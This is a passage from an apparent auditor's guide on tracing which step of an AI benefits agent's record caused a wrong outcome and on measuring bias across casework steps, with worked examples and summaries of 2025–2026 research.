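The study's best-known figure, 14.2% of steps, is the average of the two step-by-step results. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6%. Giving the judge the correct answer to the task improved its results, raising step-by-step accuracy on short records from 15.3% to 25.5%. An auditor who has already re-investigated a case knows the correct outcome and should give it to the judge.

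These accuracy figures are out of date, but researchers still use the records. The records come from agents answering questions that require searching the web or reading files, and the agents in the short records ran on an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. None of the tasks is casework, where a claimant might reply or the law might require notice. Current agents also make different mistakes, so a method's success on these records is only indirect evidence of how well it would work on a benefits agent.

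The benchmark's answers are also uncertain. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the 184 records, or 27 minutes per record, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations before the three discussed them and agreed.

### Checking rules and tracing dependencies

A judge may do better if a program first checks the record against explicit rules. AgentRx does this and gives its judge a list of confirmed rule violations. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AgentRx for comparison in *Defa*, where it found the right step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When records with three recent models.

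In casework, many of the rules already exist as legal duties. A check for "confirm the reference number before accepting a match" would flag step 2 of Ana's case, and a check for "write to the person before opening a debt" would flag step 4. The judge still has to work out which violation caused the wrong outcome, and the checks miss mistakes that no rule covers.

Other methods trace where each step got its information. Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FALAT*, do this in four stages, all of which rely on a language model:

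1. The model works out how the task should have gone from the instructions, the available tools and the wrong result. It doesn't see the agent's steps yet, so a plausible but mistaken line of reasoning can't mislead it.
2. It summarises the record at several levels of detail and picks out suspicious steps.
3. It labels how these steps are related. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, introduce a new error or have nothing to do with it.
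4. It keeps up to three candidates and considers whether correcting each would have produced the right result. It then compares the winner with its neighbours, up to two steps away.

In Ana's case, the calculation uses the wage record, which is on her file because of the match. A tool like FALAT could trace this chain back to step 2, but it would need the original alert and both register entries, as would any reviewer.

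In June 2026, FALAT found the step that caused the wrong outcome in 46.0% of the short Who&When records and 29.1% of the long ones. The two figures come from different underlying models, MiniMax 2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, so no single version achieved both. In its final check, FALAT uses a model to judge whether a correction would have worked, but doesn't rerun the task to confirm it.

Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, builds one graph of how steps use earlier information and another of how an error spreads. In one record, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. It retrieved the right table at step 12, left out *Demon Slayer* when it compared the lists at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. When the researchers removed the links showing how errors spread but kept the same candidate steps, accuracy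 fell from 52.7% to 40.2%, so the links seem to help.

Tracing an error back helps because the step that looks worst often results from an earlier one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover. A tool that scores each step separately may pick one of the failed recovery attempts as the cause. The paper's method, SOAP, raises the score of an earlier step when suspicious later steps depend on it.

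Investigators can also work backwards from the result. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts with the final answer and follows handoffs between agents, along with numbers and identifiers that reappear in the record. In the paper's main tests, this method was two or three percentage points more accurate than the best alternative and used 66% to 90% less text. In a benefits case, investigators could follow the payroll reference, which the agent copied from the alert to find the wages.

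*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint. If Ana says she has never worked for the employer, the search begins with the wages rather than the calculation. The method also looks for actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as sending the letter at step 4. When nobody complains, it builds a substitute complaint from whatever is known about the failure. An agency would often need this, because many people never complain.

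### Learning from earlier runs

Some tools learn what a normal run looks like and flag departures from it. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small model on 100 successful runs. The model predicts how a language model's internal representation of the task should change from step to step, and scores each step by how far it departs from that prediction. This was 200 to 5,000 times faster than asking a language model to judge the record, and more accurate in their tests.

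The tool did worse in tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, which required it to name the exact decisive step. With one underlying model, it succeeded on 16.7% of short Who&When records and 10.1% of long ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the tool was designed to flag a set of contributing steps.

The idea has a more basic problem in casework, where an unusual step may be correct and a normal one wrong. Someone with five employers and a legal guardian will have an unusual case even if the agent handles it perfectly. But Ana's case looks routine, with one match, one wage record and no missing documents. The tool could even learn to treat a common fault, such as Robodebt's income averaging, as normal.

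Tools can also learn from failures that people have labelled. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a tool to rank the steps in a record by comparing the known error with the other steps. It found the exact step in 90.9% of records from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors, but in only 27.1% of records from TraceElephant, which contains failures that arose naturally.

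Part of the gap is probably due to length, since the records average about 6 steps in the first benchmark and 27 in the second. Still, an agency that tests a tool by planting mistakes in correctly handled cases should expect the tool to do worse on real mistakes.

### Accuracy by late 2026

Simply asking a model which step caused the wrong outcome works much better with newer models than it did in 2025. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short Who&When records and Claude Opus 4.8 on long ones. The table compares their results with some of the others.

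| Method | Right step, short records | Right step, long records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o judging step by step, 2025 | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| FALAT, June 2026 (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| SOAP, October 2026 (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Best of the newer models when simply asked, October 2026 (Zheng and colleagues) | 52.4% | 39.3% |
| DeFA, October 2026 (Deng and colleagues) | 52.7% for all records together | 17.2% for records with 33 or more steps |

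The table doesn't establish which method is best, because the teams used different underlying models and different parts of the benchmark. The samples are also small. The 39.3% fits 11 correct answers out of 28, which gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues also report relative gains of 37% on short records and 14% on long ones over the strongest method in their own comparison.

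Models may be better at finding the step that caused a failure than their answers suggest. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, a small model, and it picked the right step in 47.6% of short records, compared with 12.7% when the model itself was asked step by step. To use this technique, an agency would need access to a model's internals and labelled failures to train the classifier on.

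### Replaying the case

All of these tools infer what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Replay tests that inference by restoring the case to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

The experiment closest to benefits work is *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which simulated the back office of an online shop where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contained traps such as outdated policies and two customers with the same name. The researchers collected 62 failed runs by small models, averaging 66 steps, and showed them to 13 leading models. For each failed run, each leading model had to choose one step and an action to replace it.

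The researchers then restored the system to the moment before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent finish the task five times. As a control, they did the same with the agent's original action, also five times. The score was the difference between the two success rates.

The control matters because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step and repeated the original action, 27.7% of the attempts succeeded. Without a control, even a useless diagnosis could appear to fix more than a quarter of failures.

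Grok 4.7 had the highest score, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the failures could not be fixed by any of the models.

In one failed refund case, nine of the 13 models replaced the email at step 43. With their versions, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund one step earlier, at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with the original refund.

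A successful replay shows that a correction works, but an earlier correction might also work. If an official had refused to open Ana's debt at step 7, the outcome would have been right every time, but the wrong match would have remained. To find the decisive step, investigators also need to test the earlier steps they suspect.

### What replay needs

To replay a case, investigators need its saved state at each step, including the registers as they stood that day, and a copy of the system that can't send real letters or change real payments. They also need the same model version and instructions. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, a replay shows only what a different agent would have done. Before changing anything, Canale and Soulis repeated every recorded action and checked that the system gave exactly the same responses. An agency should do the same, though it may have to build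 some of the tools itself. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) find that current testing tools offer limited support for reproducing agents' failures.

Replay also needs replies from the citizen. To test a correction at step 4, investigators have to simulate Ana's response to a letter the agent never sent. They can ask her what she would have said, but she can't reliably tell them whether she would have opened the letter in time.

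The assumed reply rate can determine the result. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 Robodebt pilots. If Ana had the same chance of replying, and any reply would have cleared her, correcting step 4 would have prevented the debt about 40% of the time. If the simulated claimant always replied at once, that figure would rise to 100%, and the missing letter would look as important as the wrong match. Investigators should try several reply rates and report the result for each.

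Finally, auditors need to repeat each run many times, because the agent may act differently each time. Suppose they replay step 2 of Ana's case 50 times with the original match and 50 times with the right one. The case ends correctly in 2 of the runs with the original match and 47 of the runs with the right one. The correction raises the chance of a correct outcome from 4% to 94%, an increase of 90 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9 points. Five runs would give a much less precise estimate, since three successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

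The formal definition treats each outcome as either a success or a failure, so investigators have to decide how large a change in probability makes a step decisive. They should do this before seeing the results. For example, they might require that a correction raise the chance of a correct outcome from below 10% to above 90%.

When nobody knows what the right action would have been, investigators can let the agent make the decision again, as Shah (2026) does in *Causal Agent Replay*. However, the agent then also makes every later decision again. Suppose it confuses the two Novaks at step 2 in 60% of runs and everything else goes well. Restarting at step 1 or step 2 would give the right outcome 40% of the time, and restarting at step 3 almost never would. Step 1 therefore looks as important as step 2, although the agent read the alert correctly at step 1. To avoid this error, Shah looks for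 the latest step at which a new decision still makes a detectable difference, which is step 2 here.

Investigators can also change the evidence and leave the decision to the agent. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) removes one document from a list of search results and reruns the task from that point. In Ana's case, investigators could remove her entry from the search results and see whether the agent picks Anna or refers the match to staff.

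### When either mistake would have been enough

Replaying a case with one correction at a time can miss the cause. Suppose Elena Costa claims a benefit. At step 3 the agent counts wages from a job she has left, which puts her above the income limit. At step 4 it overlooks the proof of residence she has already sent. Either mistake is enough for a refusal, so correcting only one of them doesn't change the outcome.

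| What investigators correct | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Refused |
| Income only | Refused for lack of proof of residence |
| Residence only | Refused because of income |
| Both | Approved |

Correcting either mistake alone doesn't change the outcome, so this case has no decisive step under the formal definition. An auditor who tested only one correction at a time would conclude that neither mistake caused the outcome, even though together they caused Elena to lose her benefit.

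A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, divides a result among the things that jointly produced it. To calculate it here, investigators make the corrections in every possible order, note how much each one adds, and take the average. Write 0 for a refusal and 1 for an approval:

| Order of corrections | Added by correcting income | Added by correcting residence |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then residence | 0 | 1 |
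| Residence, then income | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

When two mistakes contribute equally to a wrong outcome, Shapley values assign each half the blame. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes researchers using Shapley values to detect causes that duplicate or reinforce each other.

Shah considers the opposite situation, in which a failure happens only if both mistakes occur. Correcting either mistake prevents the failure, so correcting them one at a time assigns each full responsibility, for a total of 2 instead of 1. The Shapley value again assigns each a half. In a simple simulation where the true total was 0.91, Shah's program estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45. The program has not yet been tested in a comparable way on real agents' failures.

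The shares are the same in both situations, but Elena needed both corrections, while either would have been enough in Shah's example. The auditor should therefore report the result of each combination of corrections as well as the shares. The shares also depend on how the log divides the work. If the agent had overlooked Elena's proof of residence at two separate steps, and both needed correcting, each of the three mistakes would have a one-third share. The income mistake's share would drop from a half to a third, although the mistake itself had not changed. A Shapley share is therefore not a share of legal responsibility.

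The number of tests doubles with each additional suspected mistake. At 50 runs per combination, three suspected mistakes require 400 runs for their eight combinations, and seven require 6,400 runs for their 128. Shah reduces the work by sampling some of the possible orders at random.

Some definitions deal with Elena's case without dividing up responsibility. Rafi and colleagues look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would produce the right result, which here contains both mistakes. Yeh and colleagues count any step that was wrong at the time, was never corrected and contributed to the failure. In practice, investigators can correct the first mistake they find and run the case again with that correction in place. If the agent still refuses the claim, the new reason for refusal often leads them to the next mistake.

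### What an auditor can report

An AI tool that finds the exact step that caused a wrong outcome in about half of short records can help auditors decide where to look, but its answer doesn't establish what happened to a particular person. Auditors should base the wording of their report on the evidence.

| Evidence | What the auditor can report |
|---|---|
| An AI tool has named a step | A suspected cause, for staff to investigate |
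| A person has checked the step against the original sources and the rules | That the step was wrong |
| Controlled replays have also tested the correction | How much the correction would have raised the chance of a correct outcome, and under what assumptions |
| People have checked a random sample of the tool's answers | The estimated share of wrong outcomes that began at each step |
| The record lacks necessary evidence | The earliest error the record supports, and that the cause may lie further back |

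The last row follows advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which warns that one record may support several explanations. A range of steps is sometimes useful when the exact step is uncertain, but not if it includes every step, as "step 4, give or take three" does in a seven-step case.

It helps to run the tool more than once. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step for only 74% of them. Agreement between different models is some evidence that a step is the right one, since corrections at the step most models chose worked better on average. But GPT-6 Astra agreed with that choice most often and came only eighth at fixing the failures. A tool that explains failures well may also be less effective at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs, but by only 30.6 when it monitored the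 same runs in progress and could intervene once.

Patterns across many cases can be more reliable than the answer for any one case. Even in 2025, all three of Zhang and colleagues' judging methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in the long records. But counting more cases won't remove a consistent bias, such as a tendency to pick late steps as the cause.

Suppose a tool attributes 1,200 of 3,000 wrong outcomes to the calculation. People check a random 100 of those 1,200 and find that the calculation was the decisive step in 40, while the other 60 started with the wrong evidence. They also check 100 of the remaining 1,800 and find that the calculation was decisive in 5. Scaling up both samples gives a best estimate of 480 + 90 = 570 cases, less than half the tool's count.

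People can do all the work when there are fewer cases. Reviewing the 165 wrong cases in the earlier sampling example would take about 76 hours at the Who&When experts' pace of 27 minutes per record, plus time for calls to employers and claimants.

A person should always confirm the cause before the agency blames the claimant, makes a finding against an official or supplier, or changes how the agent treats everyone. A person should also confirm it before the agency calls a mistake a one-off, because the agency will then stop looking for other people affected. That person must be free to conclude that the cause is unknown. The agency can cancel Ana's debt and restore her payment as soon as reviewers establish that the wages weren't hers, even if nobody has confirmed the cause yet.

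## Measuring bias at each step and across the whole case

Cancelling Ana Novak's debt corrects her own case, but an auditor still has to find out whether people with names like hers get more false matches than everyone else. This requires comparing groups of people at every step, because a gap between groups can arise even when the agent applies each rule identically.

Suppose the agency closes a claim if the documents it requested don't arrive on time. The agent asks 20% of group A and 30% of group B for documents. In both groups, a quarter of those asked miss the deadline.

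| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Asked for documents | 2,000 (20%) | 3,000 (30%) |
| Missed the deadline, as a share of those asked | 500 (25%) | 750 (25%) |
| Lost benefit, as a share of everyone reviewed | 5% | 7.5% |

People in group B are 50% more likely to lose their benefit, entirely because of whom the agent chooses to ask. An auditor who examined only the closures would miss this, because both groups face the same rule and deadline and have the same 25% closure rate. Reading all 1,250 closed files wouldn't help either, since each closure followed the rule.

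If 35% of group B missed the deadline, perhaps because the letters were in their second language, 10.5% of the group would lose benefit. The ratio between the groups would then be 1.5 for the requests and 1.4 for the missed deadlines, which multiply to 2.1 overall.

### Fair steps that add up to an unfair case

Computer scientists call a series of decisions a pipeline when each stage passes on only some of the people who reach it. In *Fair Pipelines*, Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017) asked when fair stages produce a fair result, using the example of an employer that chooses whom to interview and then whom to hire. They counted a stage as fair if qualified people in both groups had the same chance of passing it. They also allowed for deliberate preference towards a disadvantaged group, and proved that the ratios between the groups' chances multiply from one stage to the next, as in the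 example above.

The proof requires every stage to measure fairness among the same people, those who are suitable for the job. In practice, the first stage often uses its own standard. Someone may be suitable but have a poor CV because nobody showed them how to write one. An interview stage that treated everyone with a good CV equally would look fair but still shut out more of the suitable people in one group than in the other.

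Benefits agencies have the same problem with paperwork. Suppose 5% of eligible people in group A and 15% in group B have no standard payslips, because their employers pay them in cash. An agent that passes everyone with payslips and nobody without them applies the same rule to both groups, but it shuts out three times as large a share of eligible people in group B. The calculation at the next step could still be fair to everyone who reached it. Bower and colleagues add that a later stage can't always make up for an unfair early one. In casework, even a generous appeals panel can't help people who gave up before they received a decision.

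Steps that are each fair can also produce an unfair result together. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, who compete to show a person one advert. Each may choose its audience fairly, but people whom the household advertiser wants never see the job. Something similar could happen if an agent checked each file for fraud and considered only the remaining files for a hardship payment. Suppose two claimants are in equal need, and each has a 50% chance of the payment if the agent considers them. The fraud check holds back one of them 10% of the time and the other 40% of the time, for reasons that are legitimate in a fraud check. Their overall chances of the payment are then 45% (0.9 × 0.5) and 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

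Dwork and Ilvento also show that components which look unfair on their own can form a fair system. So auditors can't determine whether a system is fair by testing its components separately.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) prove in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* that two stages can be unfair to any degree when combined, even if each is fair on its own. For example, an agency might draw one of ten districts by lot each month and consider its residents for extra help. Staff then approve everyone if one favoured district is drawn and refuse everyone if any other district is drawn. Both steps would pass a separate check, because every district has the same chance of being drawn and staff treat everyone in the chosen district alike. Only someone who compared results across several months would notice the bias.

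### Building matched cases

In data from live cases, the effect of belonging to a group is hard to separate from the effect of related factors, such as irregular pay. Testers can separate them with matched cases, which are identical in every relevant fact except one personal characteristic. The flip rate is the share of matched cases in which the agent's action differs.

Changing one characteristic of a case without changing anything else is hard. For *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman took social workers' descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority's records and had a language model rewrite each with the gender reversed. Rickman first removed records that would describe a different situation after the change, such as those that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy, then removed pairs that no longer matched sentence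 by sentence. This left 617 usable pairs from 3,046 people's records.

Models then summarised both versions. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Gemma's summaries focused more on men's physical and mental health and played down women's needs more often. These were small models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how a current model would behave. Rickman also didn't test whether the summaries changed anyone's care. But an audit of final decisions would overlook a step like this. An official who treated every one of Gemma's summaries fairly could still give women less help.

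The measuring tool can be biased as well. Rickman tried three programs that score how positive a text sounds, and dropped one because it gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same original record. An agency that uses an AI reviewer to compare the agent's letters should run the same check on the reviewer.

Names are a more common way to signal a characteristic, but they also signal social class, so testers should use several names for each group and check whether one or two of them account for the result. People also reveal things about themselves in how they write. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added identically worded questions to the end of 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and chatbots. Some questions gave all the relevant facts about a person and asked whether they were eligible for a US government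 benefit. Both models tested, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to answer yes to women and non-binary people than to men.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to benefits work, though answering a yes or no question at the end of an unrelated chat is very different from handling a case. The conversations also weren't strictly matched. People talked about different subjects, and some may have stated their gender, so writing style may not explain the whole difference. The findings of Kearney and colleagues are still a good reason for testers to vary the claimant's letters as well as the name on the file.

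Testers should run each matched pair in two ways. To test a single step, such as step 4, they can start both versions from the same prepared file and check whether the agent treats them differently at that step. They can then run both versions from the first alert to the last action to measure the combined effect of any differences. In the full run, as in a replay, the result depends partly on how the simulated claimant responds. If both versions reply to every letter in the same way, the test measures how the agent treats people but misses any harm from letters that one group finds harder to understand.

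### How a doubled risk can vanish in the flip rate

An agent may act differently when it gets the same case twice, so some flips between matched cases would have happened even if the cases were identical. The instability floor is how often the agent's action differs between two runs of the same case.

Suppose the agent denies a claim 10% of the time when the claimant belongs to group A and 20% of the time when an otherwise identical claimant belongs to group B. Running each version once can end in four ways:

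| Result | Chance |
|---|---|
| Denies both | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% |
| Denies only the claimant in group A | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% |
| Denies only the claimant in group B | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% |
| Denies neither | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% |

The expected flip rate is 8% + 18% = 26%. The floor is 18% for the group A version (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) and 32% for the group B version (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), an average of 25%. Belonging to group B doubles the risk of denial, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor.

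Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, show that this always happens with yes-or-no actions:

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (difference in probability)²

Here the difference is 0.1, and its square is 0.01. Because squaring shrinks small differences, a flip rate close to the floor is not evidence of fairness. Testers also need to measure the floor for both versions. If they had measured it only for group B, the flip rate of 26% would have been below the floor of 32%, and the agent would have seemed to flip less often than a fair agent would.

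The remedy is to record which claimant was worse off in each flip. In 18% of pairs the agent denies only the claimant in group B, and in 8% only the claimant in group A. The difference is the full ten percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired data, uses only the pairs with different results and calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if a coin toss decided each one. In 100 pairs, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. In 200 pairs with the same proportions (36 to 16), the probability is less than 1%.

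A signed comparison can still miss bias that runs in both directions. If the agent were harsher on self-employed women and on men who care for a relative, the two effects might cancel out. Testers should also report results for each type of case, and run some pairs many times to estimate the effect on each of those pairs.

Bellibatlu and colleagues built a test system called FairMedAgent to see how large the floor is in practice. An agent assessed an invented patient, ordered tests, received fixed results, reassessed the patient, prescribed treatment and wrote up the case. They scored six yes-or-no actions, including hospital admission and referral. They used 16 patients and, for most models, ran each one ten times with nothing changed.

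The main model, which the service used in the study identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave answers that differed from each other in 8.7% of comparisons. This rate, the floor, ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. The two extremes came from Qwen3 4B and Phi-3 Mini, the two smallest models whose size is public, so size did not predict the floor. An agency therefore can't rely on a floor measured in someone else's test.

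It can't use a single floor for the whole case either. For the main model, the floor was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The model had been given no criteria for advising caution, which may explain part of the disagreement. Similarly, if a benefits agent had to mark documents as "suspicious" without a definition, a high floor might mean that the agency had never decided what counts as suspicious.

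Turning off the randomness in how a model picks its words removed the floor for three of the four models that ran on the researchers' own computer, but not for a model hosted by an outside company. Testers should in any case use the same settings as the live agent. With randomness off, an agent with a 49% chance of denying one group and a 51% chance of denying the other might always approve the first and always deny the second, while a difference between 10% and 20% wouldn't show.

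A small pilot by the same team shows how easily variation between identical runs could be mistaken for discrimination. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 actions. Rerunning the case with the original description changed 5. The researchers later found that they had accidentally worded some prompts differently, so they drew no conclusion about bias.

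### Results from hiring and credit

The other large tests of agents come from hiring, credit and medicine. Their methods will probably apply to benefits casework better than the percentages they report.

For *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected 7,909 decisions by four models about job applicants, loans and emergency patients. Each profile appeared under names that each suggested one of six combinations of race and gender. Every decision came from a single call to a model, despite the word "agent" in the title. In one condition the model could request more information, but it received none and had to decide anyway. Two of the researchers also worked on FairMedAgent.

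The effects were small. Four of the 34 combinations of model, field and prompt showed a consistent difference between the groups, all in hiring. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. In one combination, the model advanced 50% of profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The first rate is 77% of the second, which is below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use as a warning sign in employment, but the comparison is based on only 24 invented profiles.

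For casework, the more interesting measure is how often the model asked for more information. In hiring, the main model asked about 16.7% of the time for Black women's names and 8.3% for each of three other groups. With 60 decisions per group, that is ten requests against five, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore doesn't establish a gap in requests, but it also doesn't rule out one large enough to matter in a caseload of 100,000.

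Morla and colleagues also caught an error in their earlier draft that an auditor could easily repeat. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs of the same case. Six random numbers usually spread out more than two, and with bell-shaped noise the spread is about 2.25 times as large even if no group is at a disadvantage. The draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4 as evidence of disparity, but this effect accounted for nearly all of it. An auditor comparing six ethnic groups needs to estimate how large a gap noise alone would produce among six groups.

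A much bigger hiring study, *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found larger differences in the process than in the outcome. The researchers had committees of AI agents judge altered versions of real CVs, and recorded the agents' private assessments, arguments, scores and votes. Their method, SCOPED-Hiring, produced 311,494 records from three models. Adding a career gap to a CV made little difference to the hiring rate. But with GPT-5.4-mini, agents privately flagged gap-related concerns for 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without one.

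Part of that difference is unsurprising because a career gap gives an agent something to mention. The researchers also detected concerns partly by searching for particular words. In a later experiment on the same system, the committees hired 92.5% of candidates before any changes. If the rate was similar in the main study, outcomes had little room to differ, whatever concerns the agents raised.

Zhao and colleagues also used a form to ask the agents what they would investigate further, and found differences between identity groups there too. Nobody carried out these investigations, and no candidate had to answer a question. The form itself may have prompted suspicions that wouldn't otherwise have appeared. A benefits agency, by contrast, sends its requests as letters, which an auditor can count.

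The later experiment tested ways to reduce the differences. A general reminder to avoid bias didn't reduce the researchers' overall measure of unfairness. Specific instructions, such as requiring job-related evidence before treating a career gap as a risk, cut the measure by 72.3% and lowered the hiring rate by less than two percentage points. The measure combines many indicators, so this doesn't mean that 72.3% fewer candidates were treated unfairly. The result is still a good reason to find the biased step before rewriting an agent's instructions.

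Several models working together can be more biased than any of them alone. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025), Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues had groups of three models discuss whether someone earned over $50,000 or was a credit risk, and measured how much more accurate the answers were for one gender than for the other. On the income question, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo had accuracy gaps of 10.8 to 11.5 percentage points alone. Together they had a gap of 13.3 or 13.6 points, depending on the discussion format. Another trio had a smaller gap together than any of its members had alone.

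Discussion usually made little difference to this gap, and the median change was a slight improvement. But in the worst 5% of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38% on the income question and 45% on the credit question. The income test used only 488 people, so about a dozen answers could produce a change of two or three points, and some of the variation may be noise. Madigan and colleagues looked only at gender and used two well-known datasets. Dividing the work made little difference to bias in Arslan's simulation, but an agency whose system passes cases between several models can't predict whether bias will rise or fall, so it has to test the models together.

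### Comparing groups in live cases

Once the agent handles real claims, the auditor can count what happens to each group at every step. The logs contain the document requests, waiting times, closures and referrals for the whole caseload, so the auditor can compare groups without drawing a sample. People need to re-investigate cases only to judge whether an action was correct.

Auditors need two figures for each step, like those in the table of document requests. The share of people who reached a step and then had a bad result shows the effect of that step. The share of the whole group who had that result shows the accumulated effect of the steps so far. Auditors should also start counting before the agent opens a case. IBTimes UK reports that the British trial of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review has raised concerns about bias and about stress for claimants. If such a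 model picked one group twice as often, a comparison that started with the people under review would not show the difference, even if staff then decided every case perfectly.

Many agencies don't know which group a claimant belongs to. They can ask on an optional form, kept separate from the agent and its files. But people who lose their benefit because they missed a deadline for documents are probably also less likely to fill in an optional form, so the figures may leave them out. The auditor should report how many people have no group recorded for each type of outcome.

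Auditors can instead infer each person's group from names or postcodes, but this tends to understate gaps between groups. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the inference is wrong for 20% of the people in each. The true rates of lost benefit, 5% and 7.5%, would appear as 5.5% and 7%, so the gap would shrink from 2.5 percentage points to 1.5. Inference from names would be an especially poor choice for studying false matches, because the program that guesses ethnicity may make mistakes on the same names as the agent.

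A gap between groups may also reflect differences in their circumstances. Suppose the agent asks 40% of people with irregular earnings for documents, and 10% of people with steady pay, whichever group they belong to. If a third of group A and two-thirds of group B have irregular earnings, the agent will ask 20% of group A and 30% of group B, the same gap as in the opening example. A matched-case test would find no bias, because changing a claimant's group while keeping their earnings the same would not change how often the agent asks for documents.

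The requests may still be unjustified. If the agency could get the same information from employers' payroll returns, it is putting group B to more trouble for no good reason. Many legal systems treat a neutral rule that burdens one group more, without sufficient justification, as a form of discrimination. The auditor should therefore report the gap both before and after accounting for earnings, and check whether the requests achieved anything. If 30% of the requests to group A led to a corrected award but only 15% of those to group B did, the agent may be asking group B on weaker grounds. The auditor should test this with matched cases, since such averages can differ for other reasons.

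Some adjustments would hide the bias. If officials used to review group B too often, its members will have more past reviews on file. An auditor who compared only people with the same number of past reviews would treat the result of old bias as a legitimate difference in circumstances.

When people have to judge whether each case is correct, the sample size limits what the auditor can detect. For two groups with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

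n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For error rates of 4% and 6%, the auditor needs about 1,860 cases per group, or 3,720 in all. That is about twice the 1,825 needed to estimate the error rate of the whole caseload. A group with 100 cases a month would take more than a year and a half to reach 1,860, even if reviewers examined every case.

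Gaps earlier in the process are often easier to detect, because they affect more people. The auditor would need about 1,470 people per group to detect the difference between 5% and 7.5% losing their benefit, but only about 290 to detect the difference between 20% and 30% receiving a request. If a group is small, the auditor may be able to detect a problem in the requests long before there are enough cases to detect one in the closures.

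### When the process differs but the outcomes are equal

Suppose the agency in the opening example extends its deadline and everyone replies in time. Nobody loses benefits, but the agent still asks 20% of group A and 30% of group B for documents. People disagree about whether an auditor should count this as unfair.

Zhao and colleagues argue that it is, and they point out that some audits of hiring software, such as those New York City requires, focus on selection rates or scores and could overlook it. In benefits work, the gap places a larger burden on group B. If finding the documents takes two hours, group B spends 6,000 hours on it and group A spends 4,000. A process gap is also a warning about future outcomes, because group B would lose more benefits if the agency shortened the deadline again.

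Equal outcomes sometimes require unequal treatment at individual steps. People who have worked abroad may need to send more documents because the agency has no record of their foreign earnings. If the agent asked them for documents no more often than it asked anyone else, it would get more of their awards wrong. Dwork and Ilvento similarly found that components that look unfair can combine into a fair system.

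Equal treatment can also be worse for both groups than unequal treatment. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one model acting alone flagged more than 87% of both Black and white British candidates for investigation. When the same model ran as a committee, it flagged 35.7% of the Black candidates and 30.5% of the white ones. An auditor who reported only the difference between groups would prefer the single agent, even though both groups would have faced far fewer investigations under the committee if the investigations had been real.

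Dwork and colleagues suggest that the right comparison depends on how people experience the stages. If interviews closely follow screening, candidates may care only about their overall chance of getting the job. But if a promotion decision comes years after hiring, the people who already have the job will judge it separately. A claimant with no income who waits three weeks for a decision experiences the wait as a separate harm, whatever the agency decides.

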